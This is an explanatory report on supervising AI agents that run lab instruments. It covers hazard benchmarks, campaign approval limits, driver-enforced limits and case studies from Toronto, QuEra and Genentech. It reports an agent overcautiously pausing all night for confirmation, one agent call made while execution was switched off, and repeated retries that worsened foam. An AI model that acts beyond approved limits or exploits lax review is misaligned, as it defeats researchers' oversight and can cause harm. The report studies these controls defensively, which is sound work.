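*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces LabSafety Bench, the best-known test of whether models recognise laboratory hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, from which its developers derived 3,128 further tasks in which models must identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. The developers conclude that current models are still far from reliable enough for safe laboratory operation, and worry that an "illusion of understanding" will lead researchers to trust unsafe answers.

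In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with a more demanding test on similar material. They used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists to photograph a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. From these scenes they built 164 tasks, ranging from a single grasp to work that requires moving around the laboratory, and graded each by danger. Harmless tasks may go ahead, and low-risk ones need verification or correction. The model should stop and alert someone if the risk is moderate, and refuse if it is high.

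In the first test, each model answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In the second, it had to identify the unsafe factors and the hazards they created, and write a plan of action. The overall safety score is the average of ten measures from the second test. The table shows results for people with relevant training and for five of the models. Its last column gives the share of moderate- and high-risk tasks in which the model rated the danger too low.

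| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Plans matching the experts' | Danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 87.3 | 85.4% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 42.1% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 41.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 32.9% | 28.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.1% | 17.6 | 0.0% | 97.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had identical multiple-choice scores, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points. InternVL3.5-8B scored only a point lower than them on the multiple-choice questions but far lower on everything else. Its plans scored almost zero even for feasibility, so it may have failed to write usable plans. Across the models in the full results, the safety score averaged 32 points below the multiple-choice score. Some of this gap could come from the scoring alone, since the two scores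 measure different things, but the gap for people was less than five points.

GPT-5.2, which had the highest safety score of any model, found 70% of the unsafe factors that human annotators had marked, but only 42% of the factors it named matched theirs. The people found 85%, and 90% of what they named matched. Some of GPT-5.2's extra warnings may have been reasonable, since annotators can overlook things too. Still, a chemist who relied on it to screen plans would have to read many warnings and would miss nearly a third of the marked factors.

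GPT-4o also judged how feasible the plans were under the safety constraints. It gave GPT-5.2's plans an average score of 86.6 out of 100 and the people's plans 88.4. But only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched the experts' plans, compared with 85% of the people's. A plan can be safe without matching the experts', but this is also true of the people's plans. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o judging too leniently, which is why they compared the plans with the experts'.

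Much of the difficulty seems to be seeing the hazard. Models that identified more of the unsafe factors also did better on the dangerous tasks. Attention maps showed that the models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent glassware, and sharper images helped. Removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet perform substantially worse, so such rules are worth including even though a model may not follow them.

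These scores probably understate what newer models can do. GPT-5.2 wrote many of the candidate tasks from examples by human experts, which may have favoured that model in the comparison. The people in the baseline were trained annotators, who may have been more likely than a model to describe a hazard in the terms the answer key used. Neither possible bias easily explains why models did so much better on multiple choice than on the open tasks.

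A multiple-choice question makes a hazard easier for a model to identify because it hints that something may be wrong, describes or shows the relevant scene, and includes the right answer among the options. An agent in the middle of a synthesis has to notice the hazard without being asked, and then stop a task it was told to finish. Tests of the microscope agent AILA showed a similar gap between what a model knows and how well it operates an instrument.

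Even LABSHIELD doesn't test operation, because it used the robot only to collect images and scored the models' plans as text. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs* describes how operation can go wrong when a hazard model, a planner and a robot each do their job correctly but don't share the same information. The hazard model might approve a reaction at the concentration listed in the database, and the planner and robot might then follow the procedure exactly, using a bottle that somebody has since refilled with a stronger solution.

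## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Someone who works in the laboratory may know that a colleague has refilled a bottle with a stronger solution, even if nobody recorded it. That knowledge can prevent an accident only if the agent has to ask before it uses the bottle. But an agent that asks before every step can't get much done overnight, so the laboratory has to decide which steps need a person's approval.

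### Every action, a whole campaign or only the exceptions

The strictest rule is that a person must approve every action. ChemCrow applies this rule to syntheses, because the tool that launches them always prompts the user, and R&D World lists human review before execution among AutoLabs' safeguards. The rule suits work with few actions, each slow or expensive. If a synthesis takes a day and uses up an expensive starting material, a chemist can spare five minutes to read the plan.

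An injection of 0.2 microlitres rarely warrants a person's attention. During the Toronto measurements, the researcher once sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes, while the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. If each injection had needed separate approval, the work would have stopped at the first one.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by having the researcher approve the whole campaign once. That one approval covers dozens of injections, and the researcher can see the complete plan before giving it. But a mistake in the approved limits applies to every injection made under them.

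A laboratory can also let the agent proceed by default and ask only about exceptions. Someone then has to define the exceptions in advance, and ordinary software should detect them where it can, because an agent that decides when to ask won't ask about a problem it has failed to notice. The Toronto prompt's rule about weak reference peaks would be easy to turn into a software check, because it sets a minimum peak area of 340,000. A program could compare each reference peak with that minimum and ask the researcher after, say, two invalid wells in a row.

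These arrangements work together, too. A laboratory might approve a campaign of measurements once but require a separate approval for each new synthesis.

### Four kinds of permission

A researcher who approves "the experiment" may be granting several permissions at once. The blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* by elmerdata.ai treats judging a measurement, using up fresh material, and changing a parameter as separate permissions. An agent could also change the objective. That change is easy to overlook because it may not require an unusual command.

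On the Toronto plate, permission to measure let the agent choose which well to inject next. Measuring consumed a little material, but 30 injections use only 6 microlitres. The reactions on the plate took 16 hours, so permission to consume material would have mattered far more if the agent could have ordered a second plate.

Changing a parameter such as the separation method can make results impossible to compare, even though the chromatograph can run many methods safely. Peak areas and the times at which compounds emerge are comparable only within one method. If the agent had switched methods halfway through the plate, the later measurements could have been good but not comparable with the earlier ones.

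The objective was to find the conditions that made the most dye. Two of the oxidant systems, both based on sodium hypochlorite, used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than potassium permanganate. An agent that switched to ranking wells by how much starting material had disappeared could therefore have recommended the wrong oxidant while sending the instrument exactly the same commands.

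A command's name is a poor guide to the permission it needs. As elmerdata.ai points out, a command labelled "read" can use up material or expose a specimen. For example, taking another image consumes material if the electron beam damages the specimen.

### The limits the Toronto researcher approved

In Toronto, the researcher describes the campaign's purpose, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the allowed wells. Software first checks that the instrument can run the proposed method. A panel with buttons to approve or deny the plan then appears in the conversation. If the researcher denies the plan, it remains a draft that the agent can revise and present again.

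After approval, software checks each request against those limits, and the agent cannot access the instrument directly. It also cannot approve its own campaign, run an unregistered sample, delete records or alter the log of its tool calls. Under the four permissions, it may measure and use up tiny amounts of sample, but it may not change the method or the objective. Because the agent writes the first draft of both, this restriction depends on the researcher reading that draft carefully.

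The limit on injections applied only to the campaign, so it covered only part of what the agent measured. The agent had made 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign, and there had been one injection of solvent during method development. The campaign added 20 to these 12, for a total of 32. A limit on the plate instead of the campaign could have covered them all.

About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step.

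The researcher was entitled to raise the limit, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But the software checks each request against the record, so anyone who can edit the record can change what the software allows. The trapped-ion control system described earlier ties each approval to the exact contents of a program. The same technique would have made the edited limits invalid until the researcher approved them again.

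The researcher's message also changed the agent's task from finding the best well with a limited number of injections to measuring every well. The agent could still choose the order and the repeats.

### Twelve refusals in 465 calls

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, all within the first 52 minutes shown in the team's timeline.

| Reason | Requests |
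|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| "Agent execution" was switched off | 1 |

The software refused 12 of 465 calls (2.6%), but it refused physical actions more often than that. The agent submitted only 31 injections, so most of its calls must have done something else, yet ten of the refusals concerned injections. If each accepted injection took one call, the software refused about a quarter of the attempted injections.

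Nine of the 12 refused requests had coordination problems, such as duplicating another request or needing a busy instrument. Two more would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. Only the request made with the switch off was an attempt to act before the researcher had allowed it. Each refusal included an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, when another session had the instrument, the agent resubmitted the wells one at a time.

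No refusal involved an unapproved method, a forbidden well or an exhausted budget. The campaign therefore shows that those limits allowed useful work, but gives little evidence that they would stop a violation. Deliberately submitting bad requests, as the trapped-ion team did with its adversarial scripts, would test this directly.

Of the 28 wells, 26 gave usable data. The agent suspected that C4, like B2, had failed during the manual transfer. Permanganate at its highest strength, in well E4, gave the most dye. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems gave only 6.8% to 8.2% of E4's signal, and the differences between those three were too small to rank them reliably. Three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a reference sample that the team synthesised gave matching signals. Each reaction had only one well, though, so the plate can't show how much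 the yield would vary between repeats.

Nobody used the stop controls during the campaign. One cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop also blocks new submissions and prevents finished measurements from starting another turn, but it lets an injection already under way finish. That is acceptable for a seven-minute separation of a tiny sample, but it would be much less acceptable for an overheating reaction.

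Liu and colleagues haven't tested a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue. Such a test would have to show what happens to jobs already waiting, since the queue holds up to 20 runs. Without it, the evidence for supervision during a run is much weaker than the evidence for approval beforehand.

### Choosing wells on a small budget

The researcher wanted every well measured, so the physical campaign couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when it has to leave wells out. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the chromatograph with a simulator that returned the file the real instrument had recorded for each well the agent chose.

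The 23 campaigns had limits of 1 to 28 injections. A campaign succeeded if the agent named E4 as the best well. None of the six campaigns with one or two injections succeeded, but two of the three with four injections did, as did all 14 with eight or more. The agent never named a well it hadn't measured.

Most limits had three campaigns each, but the limits of 20 and 28 injections had one each. By the bound used earlier for clean records, three successes at the limit of eight injections are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. Pooling all 14 campaigns lowers the bound to 19%, but those campaigns had different limits and all used the same plate and model, Claude Opus 5.

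Under the tighter limits, the agent typically reached E4 at about its seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 injections on average and would find E4 within eight only 29% of the time. Random selection would have about a one in 6,500 chance of succeeding in all 14 campaigns, so luck is a poor explanation for the agent's results.

However, random selection is easy to beat on this plate. Each row held one oxidant at four strengths. A simple rule would be to measure all six oxidants at one strength, then measure the best oxidant at the other three. In the published ultraviolet readings, permanganate had the strongest signal at every strength, so this rule would always reach E4 within nine injections, not counting repeats of failed wells. If the starting strength and the order were random, the rule would take 6.9 injections on average, almost the same as the agent.

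That comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a good rule is easier to think of once the results are known, but the rule uses only the layout of the plate. Liu and colleagues also say that random selection is not a fair baseline, and they leave comparisons with fixed schedules and statistical optimisers for later. For now, the replay is evidence that the agent can choose sensibly under a limit, but not that a language model chooses better than a short program.

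Every campaign with 12 or more injections also recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems. However, the physical measurements couldn't reliably separate the middle three. The agent worked from the same files each time, so it could reproduce an order that a second plate might not show.

The only campaign with 28 injections gave the most useful finding for a researcher setting limits. With enough injections for the whole plate, the agent went through the wells in sequence and didn't measure E4, the best well, until its 21st injection. If the instrument had broken down after 15 injections, that campaign would have missed E4, although campaigns with half the budget found it.

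A researcher might set a high limit just to avoid interruptions, without meaning to change how the agent searches. One campaign isn't enough to establish that the limit caused the difference. Still, Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend that the approved objective specify whether to prioritize finding the best well quickly or measuring the whole plate.

### A discarded plate and a question

Two university pilots from 2026 appear to have divided decisions between the agent and the researcher quite differently. Both connected their instruments through Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a common interface between agents and devices.

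At Carnegie Mellon, an agent ran dose-response experiments, which measure how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. Anthropic reports that the agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, and worked about three times faster than the earlier procedure. According to secondhand accounts by elmerdata.ai and a company blog, noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the team used a coloured dye in place of a drug, starting at 200 micrograms per millilitre and diluting it step by step.

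The readings levelled off at high concentrations, and the curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Without human intervention, the agent discarded the plate, repeated the experiment on a fresh one starting from 100 micrograms per millilitre, and accepted the second curve, which fitted well.

The agent had therefore judged a measurement, used up a plate and changed a parameter. The blog elmerdata.ai notes that the team designed the workflow to allow this, and that an expert would probably have made the same decision. It adds that the published account does not explain how the team decided which parameters the agent could vary, how much material it could use and when it would have to ask for approval.

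Limiting repeats reduces the cost of plates and the risk that worthless measurements pass the R² test by chance. If a worthless set of measurements has a 10% chance of passing, an agent that may try five plates has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. In this case, the levelling-off gave a physical reason to repeat the experiment, which makes the second result more credible, but a reader would still need to see the rejected curve to judge that.

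Changing the concentration range can also change what researchers can learn from the experiment. If they had wanted to know what happens at 200 micrograms per millilitre, they could not have found out from the second curve, however well it fitted. A person could, for example, allow the agent to lower the top concentration to 100 once and require it to ask before going further.

Before the experiment, the Carnegie Mellon team created six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. These checks protect the run from faulty equipment, but they don't determine whether the agent should replace a usable plate or measure a different range.

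At the University of Washington, an agent monitored a quantitative PCR, a reaction that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling while an instrument measures how much has formed. Anthropic says the agent "halts the procedure at the right moment", which could mean that it decides alone. According to elmerdata.ai, the agent recognises the pattern in the curve of these measurements and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher agrees, it ends the reaction and cools the instrument to 4 °C. Only this secondhand account supports the claim that the agent asks first, so that claim is less certain than the claim that it monitors the reaction.

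If the account is right, the researcher has delegated the tedious monitoring but still makes the decision. This works only if the researcher answers quickly. If each cycle takes two minutes and the researcher takes ten minutes to reply, five more cycles will have run, and the amount of DNA may have increased as much as 32-fold.

The laboratory also has to decide what happens if nobody replies. At QuEra, a quantum-computing company in the same preview, some experiments stayed paused all night while the agent waited for confirmation. A pause like that mainly loses time, but a PCR continues while the agent waits, so the laboratory needs to choose in advance between letting it run and stopping it after a fixed delay.

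### Evidence, time and the power to refuse

At 30 seconds each, approving the agent's 465 tool calls would have taken the Toronto researcher almost four hours. Nearly all the requests were acceptable, and software caught the 12 that weren't. Somebody who has approved 400 harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully. elmerdata.ai warns of approval by reflex but offers no measurements of it. The concern is plausible, since chemists may likewise start to skim alarms if false ones are frequent.

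A laboratory could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless request, such as a second injection of pure solvent, and counting how often the reviewer notices. This would also give the reviewer's error rate, which people often leave out when they compare an agent with human supervision. elmerdata.ai argues that the fair comparison is with the laboratory's current practice, including its delays and its plate changes at 4 a.m., rather than with a person who never makes mistakes.

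Careful reviewers still need the right evidence. Suppose the agent asks to inject B2 again, and the screen shows only the well, the method and the volume. The reviewer can confirm that these are allowed, but software has already checked that. To judge whether the injection is worthwhile, the reviewer needs to know that the reference peak was missing last time, how many injections remain and which wells are still unmeasured. Some of this should come directly from instrument records, because an agent that has misread a result will probably repeat the mistake when it explains the request.

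Reviewers also need enough time to consider the alternatives, and a refusal has to prevent the action. With the Toronto panel, a refusal does prevent a campaign, because nothing reaches the queue until the researcher approves the plan. But the agent may revise a rejected plan and ask again, so a bad plan gets several chances. If a reviewer wrongly approved it 5% of the time and each reading were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of being approved within ten attempts. Showing earlier refusals beside each new request would help, as would sending a plan to a second person after two refusals.

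The person asked for approval also has to be realistically able to refuse. A student may have the authority to reject a request but hesitate if the samples will spoil within minutes and only a supervisor can authorise a replacement. Before an unattended run begins, elmerdata.ai recommends naming who may approve the procedure, who reviews departures from it and who can interrupt it. For an overnight run, the laboratory would also have to check that the person who can interrupt it will be awake or can be woken.

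## Limits built into the instrument and scripts that run without the model

When nobody is supervising an agent, the equipment may be the last safeguard against a dangerous setting. Developers can build limits into the device or its driver. They can also have the agent write a script in advance, test the script, and then run it without the model.

### Describing a limit and enforcing it

If a heater must not exceed 80 °C, the prompt can state that limit, but the model may not follow it. A driver that checks each requested temperature against the limit will reject a request for 90 °C regardless of the model's reasoning.

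In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Anthropic's Claude to a laser diode, a power supply and an optical power meter. One test checked whether Claude followed safety constraints given in its prompt. A perfect score would apply only to that model and those prompts, whereas a current limit set on the power supply would work with any model.

An enforced limit can sit in several places, and each has its own weakness.

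| Where the limit is | What happens when the agent requests 90 °C | What can defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or device description | The model may notice the problem, or may send the request anyway | Any error by the model |
| Driver | The driver rejects the request | A program that reaches the heater by another route |
| The heater's own controller | The controller refuses or caps the setting, whichever program sent it | A wrong setting or faulty firmware |
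| Thermal cut-out | A switch cuts the power if the heater gets too hot | A stuck switch, or a sensor in the wrong place |

The cut-out is an interlock that responds to the temperature rather than the request, so it also works when no command caused the overheating, for example when a relay sticks and the heater stays on. But engineers usually set a cut-out well above the working range so that small overshoots don't trip it. A cut-out set at 120 °C might prevent a fire but still let the heater ruin a sample that can't survive 90 °C.

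Capping a request instead of refusing it can also introduce errors into the data. If the agent requests 90 °C and the controller silently holds the heater at 80 °C, the agent may record the experiment as a run at 90 °C. The device should return an error or report the setting it actually used.

### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for drivers that agents can use. According to elmerdata.ai, the standard grew out of work by Alek Kemeny at Anthropic and Arco Bast, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus. Bast had put the entire state of a microscope rig into one dictionary in shared memory, where any program could look up a value.

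An MHS driver offers a small set of basic commands. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces its device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without custom software for each pair of machines.

The driver has to supply facts that an agent can't get from the device's code. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm's weight, which affects how the arm can move safely. Users add these facts to the driver as plain-language tags, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* mentions limits on an arm's speed and angles.

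The reference file therefore mixes descriptions with limits. The arm's weight is only a description, and an agent can ignore it. A maximum speed holds regardless of what the agent does, provided that the driver checks it. A laboratory can test this without a model by sending a request above the maximum and seeing whether the driver rejects it. The same test would expose a limit mistyped as 800 instead of 80.

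An agent can reach the driver by three routes: the Model Context Protocol, a command line, or code files that chain commands to several devices. Shivam, in *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI*, explains that MHS describes the hardware and standardises its interface, while the protocol is one way for an agent to reach it. A good reason to put limits in the driver is that a check there covers all three routes, while a schema on the agent's tool calls covers only the Model Context Protocol route.

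That advantage disappears if a code file can also load the manufacturer's software and send commands through it. A laboratory that relies on the driver has to prevent this, for instance by letting only the driver's account connect to the device.

MHS works with Claude, OpenAI's models and open-source models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026). It requires a device with a programmable interface, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers on devices that lack one.

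Outsiders can't yet check how the limits work. Two days after the announcement, noze found no public specification, licence, official code repository or written security model. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Anthropic has given no firm date for releasing the standard as open source. elmerdata.ai looked for an independent security evaluation and a conformance suite (tests that show whether a driver follows the standard) and found neither.

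eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* points out that the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners. Most of it concerns speed and convenience. The only test of safe behaviour that noze found was the one at Carnegie Mellon, in which the system blocked all six prepared faults. Six successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%, and because the six faults were all different, they are weak evidence of how the system would handle another kind of fault.

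### What a "read" command can do

If a laboratory lets an agent read freely and requires approval only for writing, elmerdata.ai's warning about "read" commands applies to those that start a new measurement, but not to those that only monitor values a device already produces.

Reading a heater's temperature changes almost nothing, but taking an image with a fluorescence microscope fires a laser at the sample, and the light gradually destroys the dye that makes the sample visible. If each image removes 2% of the remaining brightness, 0.98⁵⁰ or about 36% is left after 50 images. An agent that took an image every ten seconds to check the sample would reach that point in just over eight minutes, without sending a single "write" command.

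Virginie Ruetten, who images zebrafish at Janelia, says that the limits in MHS prevent an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much laser power. But a cap on power, like the exposure limit in NUANCE-MCP, doesn't prevent bleaching from repeated exposures. To prevent that, the driver has to limit the total light each sample receives and track when somebody changes the sample.

Bast's shared dictionary suggests another remedy. It lets a program look up the last recorded value without touching the sample, although the value may be out of date. If the driver offered "last image" and "new image" as separate commands, a laboratory could leave the first unrestricted and cap the total use of the second.

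### Older standards for instruments

Laboratory equipment had a common language before MHS. SiLA 2, a laboratory automation standard, has existed since 2018. Devices that use it publish typed descriptions of what they can do, and other software can find the devices over the network. According to noze, SiLA 2's definitions are public, and developers maintain implementations in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java. OPC UA is an industrial communication standard, and its extension for laboratory and analytical devices, LADS, came out in January 2024. elmerdata.ai reports that LADS can represent details such as whether a device's calibration is current, and that manufacturers can adopt it free of charge.

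| | SiLA 2 | OPC UA LADS | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In use since 2018 | Released January 2024 | Research preview since August 2026 |
| Public specification | Yes | Yes | Not at the end of August 2026 |
| What a device publishes | Typed descriptions of its functions | A model of the device, including calibration status | Read and write commands, plus a description with safety limits |
| Main intended user | Workflow software | Workflow software | Language-model agents |

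The main difference is in the last row. Workflow software can branch on a measurement, but it picks from actions fixed before the run. An agent chooses its actions during the run and may combine devices in ways nobody planned. It therefore must learn from the description what a device must not do, which a human programmer would have learned from the manual.

elmerdata.ai relays a list of complaints about SiLA 2 from the developers of a rival protocol for agents. They say that its descriptions are fixed at design time, that it can't express physical safety limits or hazard classes for each function, and that it has no way to reserve a device for one user. These critics are promoting an alternative, so a laboratory should check their claims against SiLA's own definitions. Some of the disagreement may also be about words, because a typed parameter with a maximum value already keeps a request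 in range, whether or not anyone calls it a safety limit.

Nobody has published a comparison of the same agent running the same instruments through MHS and through an older standard. Such a test could show whether descriptions written for a model reduce errors. For now, a laboratory with working SiLA 2 drivers has little safety reason to replace them, and it could put the same limits in those drivers.

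### From exploration to a fixed script

Driver limits restrict an agent while it works. A laboratory can go further and remove the agent before routine operation begins. The agent first experiments with the equipment within the limits and writes a script for the task. After people have read and tested the script, the laboratory runs it without the model.

Anthropic saw Claude adjust a laser, use a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeat the process until it could predict the effect of an adjustment. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the beam with a single command.

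A script is much faster than an agent that reasons about each movement, but the greater advantage for safety is that a person can read the script and test the same program repeatedly. An agent could complete a hundred good runs and still try something new on the next.

The script can read sensors and choose its commands based on the readings. The same readings always lead to the same commands, but the tests have to cover many starting conditions because other readings may lead to different commands. The tests also have to cover failure, because a script that stops and reports a problem is far safer than one that reports success regardless. The driver's limits still apply because the script works through the driver.

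### Recovering a laser at QuEra

QuEra builds quantum computers that control single atoms with lasers. A feedback loop holds each laser at its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. If a disturbance breaks this lock, the machine stops until somebody restores the lock. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, and sometimes the expert has had to drive in at night first.

A titanium-sapphire laser can settle at several frequencies, called modes. After a hard knock, it may settle into the wrong mode and still look stable. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that recovery requires moving the laser's coarse tuning element far enough to escape the wrong mode, then quickly easing off to catch the right one. The wavelength then has to match an absolute reference, because the lock signal alone can't show which mode the laser is in.

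Four QuEra specialists had written by hand a recovery script that followed the steps a person takes at the bench. According to noze, it worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, recovery would have taken 150 / 0.58, or about 260 seconds on average, only slightly faster than an expert. Repeating the script may have helped less than that, because it covered only the failures the specialists had thought of.

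QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated testbed, where it controlled about $700,000 worth of hardware through MHS. Four fresh instances of the model shared the work. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. After hundreds of passes overnight, the script recovered the lock in about six seconds and succeeded in 96% of the development trials.

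Claude's main improvement to the script was to replace its single sequence of steps with a decision tree that starts from the instrument readings. If the frequency has barely moved, the new script adjusts only one or two controls.

In the final test, the team introduced seven classes of disturbance, such as a blocked beam, vibration, electrical noise and frequency jumps, 100 times each. The script ran without a model and received no information about the cause. It restored the right lock in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for faults that left the wavelength unchanged and roughly 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest faults.

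QuEra traces all five misses to one condition of the test rig and says the script never reported a wrong lock as a success. QuEra doesn't say how the misses were spread across the seven classes. If all five were in one class, the success rate for that class would be 95%.

The company attributes the misses to the rig, not to the script's logic. That distinction helps an engineer fix the cause, but an unattended quantum computer stops either way. It is more reassuring that the script accurately reported its failures, because the machine can then alert a person. Those reports depend on the wavelength reference, though, and if it drifted far enough, the script could confirm the wrong mode.

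The laser also jumped modes by itself 43 times during the pilot, and the system recovered every time. At a success rate of 99.3%, 43 recoveries in a row would happen about 74% of the time, so this result is consistent with the test but doesn't show that real faults are easier to recover from. It is still useful evidence because nobody chose those faults. noze's account suggests that the 700 trials used the same set of disturbances as the development runs. If so, the trials are weaker evidence about kinds of fault that Claude never encountered.

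### Tuning with the model still in control

In a second task, Claude adjusted the twelve linked settings of the feedback loop to make the lock quieter. The model still controls this process, so the 99.3% figure doesn't apply to it.

The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour. With the new settings, it didn't drop once in about 19 hours, when the old rate would have produced about 30 drops. QuEra checked the result with a separate instrument that had not been used in the optimisation. Over most of the range, Claude's settings matched those of an experienced specialist. But the specialist's settings had left a resonance near 220 kilohertz that added noise, and Claude's settings suppressed it about a thousandfold.

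Using a separate instrument was important because an optimiser can improve its own sensor's reading by moving noise to where that sensor doesn't register it.

QuEra says that Claude worked inside a "hard safety envelope" and that none of about 12,500 trial settings made the laser jump modes. Some settings broke the laser's lock, but the software detected this and restored the earlier settings. This approach is sensible for a laser, which works as before once the lock returns, but it would not protect a protein sample or a reaction mixture.

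### Where the accounts differ

QuEra's results appear in its own post, a press release and a case study that Anthropic published. The test figures are the same in all three, but several other details differ.

| | Case study published by Anthropic, as others report it | QuEra's own post |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write the earlier script | Several months | Two to three weeks |
| Success rate of the earlier script | 58% | Not given |
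| Improvement from tuning | About ten times quieter | Noise cut by a factor of five |
| Work overnight | Some experiments waited for approval | The agent worked continuously |

Some of these differences may be harmless. Four people working for two to three weeks do eight to twelve weeks of labour, which someone could describe as months. The tenfold figure for the tuning refers to an error voltage in the feedback loop, which fell from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts, while QuEra's factor of five refers to frequency noise. The missing 58% is a bigger problem because the comparison with the old script depends on it, and neither account shows that the old script faced the same 700 trials.

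The overnight waits matter most to anyone planning unattended work. According to noze, they happened because Claude often stopped for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky. QuEra's team said it preferred an overly cautious agent to one that wasn't cautious enough. The waits came from the model's judgment rather than a limit in the driver, so another model might have gone ahead. The finished script makes no such judgments, so it doesn't wait.

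A press release from QuEra (2026) says that engineers reviewed every step. Hundreds of passes ran unattended, so much of that review must have happened afterwards. It was still useful, because a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing an approach that looked right but was wrong.

The release also describes the laser as part of a quantum computer, although the work took place on the testbed and QuEra plans to move to live machines next. It says that agents stay within the devices' limits "by default", while the company's post says that MHS enforces the limits independently of the model. Users can often change defaults, and without the specification, outsiders can't tell who could change this one.

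### Bubbles in a protein assay

Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate the BCA assay, a routine measurement of how much protein a sample contains. The automated assay requires a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader to work in sequence. Claude first had to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of albumin, a protein that makes the liquid more viscous. It chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for albumin, and Genentech's specialists considered both reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

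Then bubbles formed in a protein solution. Bubbles change how much liquid the pipette draws, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface and distort the final optical reading. Claude received an error and tried again in the same well with different settings. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Claude had mistaken a physical problem for a software failure and that its response produced more foam. Researchers had to explain that bubbles had caused the error and that Claude needed to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed these instructions for the rest of the run.

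A limit in the liquid handler would probably not have helped, because such limits protect the machine, and the machine was not at risk. The handler has to allow 140 microlitres per second because that is the right speed for water, so it also allows that speed for albumin, where it is 14 times the speed Claude had found best. The right limit depends on the liquid, and a driver that has data only on pumps and tips can't set it.

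A limit on retries would have worked better. For example, the software could allow one retry after a fluid error, then block that well and ask a person. Such a limit doesn't depend on recognising bubbles, so it could also stop other failures that get worse with each attempt. Genentech saved the lesson in reusable written skills for handling liquids. That should help the model next time, but a skill only describes what to do, so the software would still need to count retries to enforce the limit.

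Tetsuwan Scientific, another partner in the preview, had a camera that detected bubbles in a tube of reagent. In Anthropic's account, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. In Tetsuwan's account, as recounted by elmerdata.ai, the system also asked a person over Slack to carry the plate to the centrifuge and back. Unlike Genentech's error message, the camera gave the agent direct evidence of the physical problem, but the recovery still needed a person on site.

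Tetsuwan also had a problem that no limit on a device would have caught. To improve its predictions of pipetting precision, the company measured 9,143 dispenses and found that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. The pumps had stayed within their ranges, and each reading had recorded what was in the well. Tetsuwan had to change the experiment, for instance by filling the wells to a constant volume beforehand and randomising the order of the dispenses.

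## What restriction costs in flexibility

When Tetsuwan found that evaporation was distorting its measurements, its staff changed the experiment. An agent restricted to approved methods could not have done that, even if it had worked out the cause. Most limits rule out some useful actions like this, but which ones depends on the limit.

Flexibility includes at least four abilities. An agent running a familiar reaction for a chemist may need to understand a new goal ("use half as much solvent"), compose a new procedure (adding a filtration between two known steps), investigate an unexpected result (a by-product that glows under ultraviolet light) or recover from a fault (a blocked needle).

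| Restriction | New goals | New procedures | Unexpected results | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed operations | Little effect | Only what the operations can express | Only within the permitted ranges | No improvised movements |
| Approved methods | The goal must suit a listed method | None | Only if a listed method can measure them | Only the recoveries written into the method |
| Campaign limits | Fixed at approval | Few or none | Only on the approved samples | Retries use up the budget |
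| Approval of every action | Little effect | Slower | Slower | The agent waits for a person |
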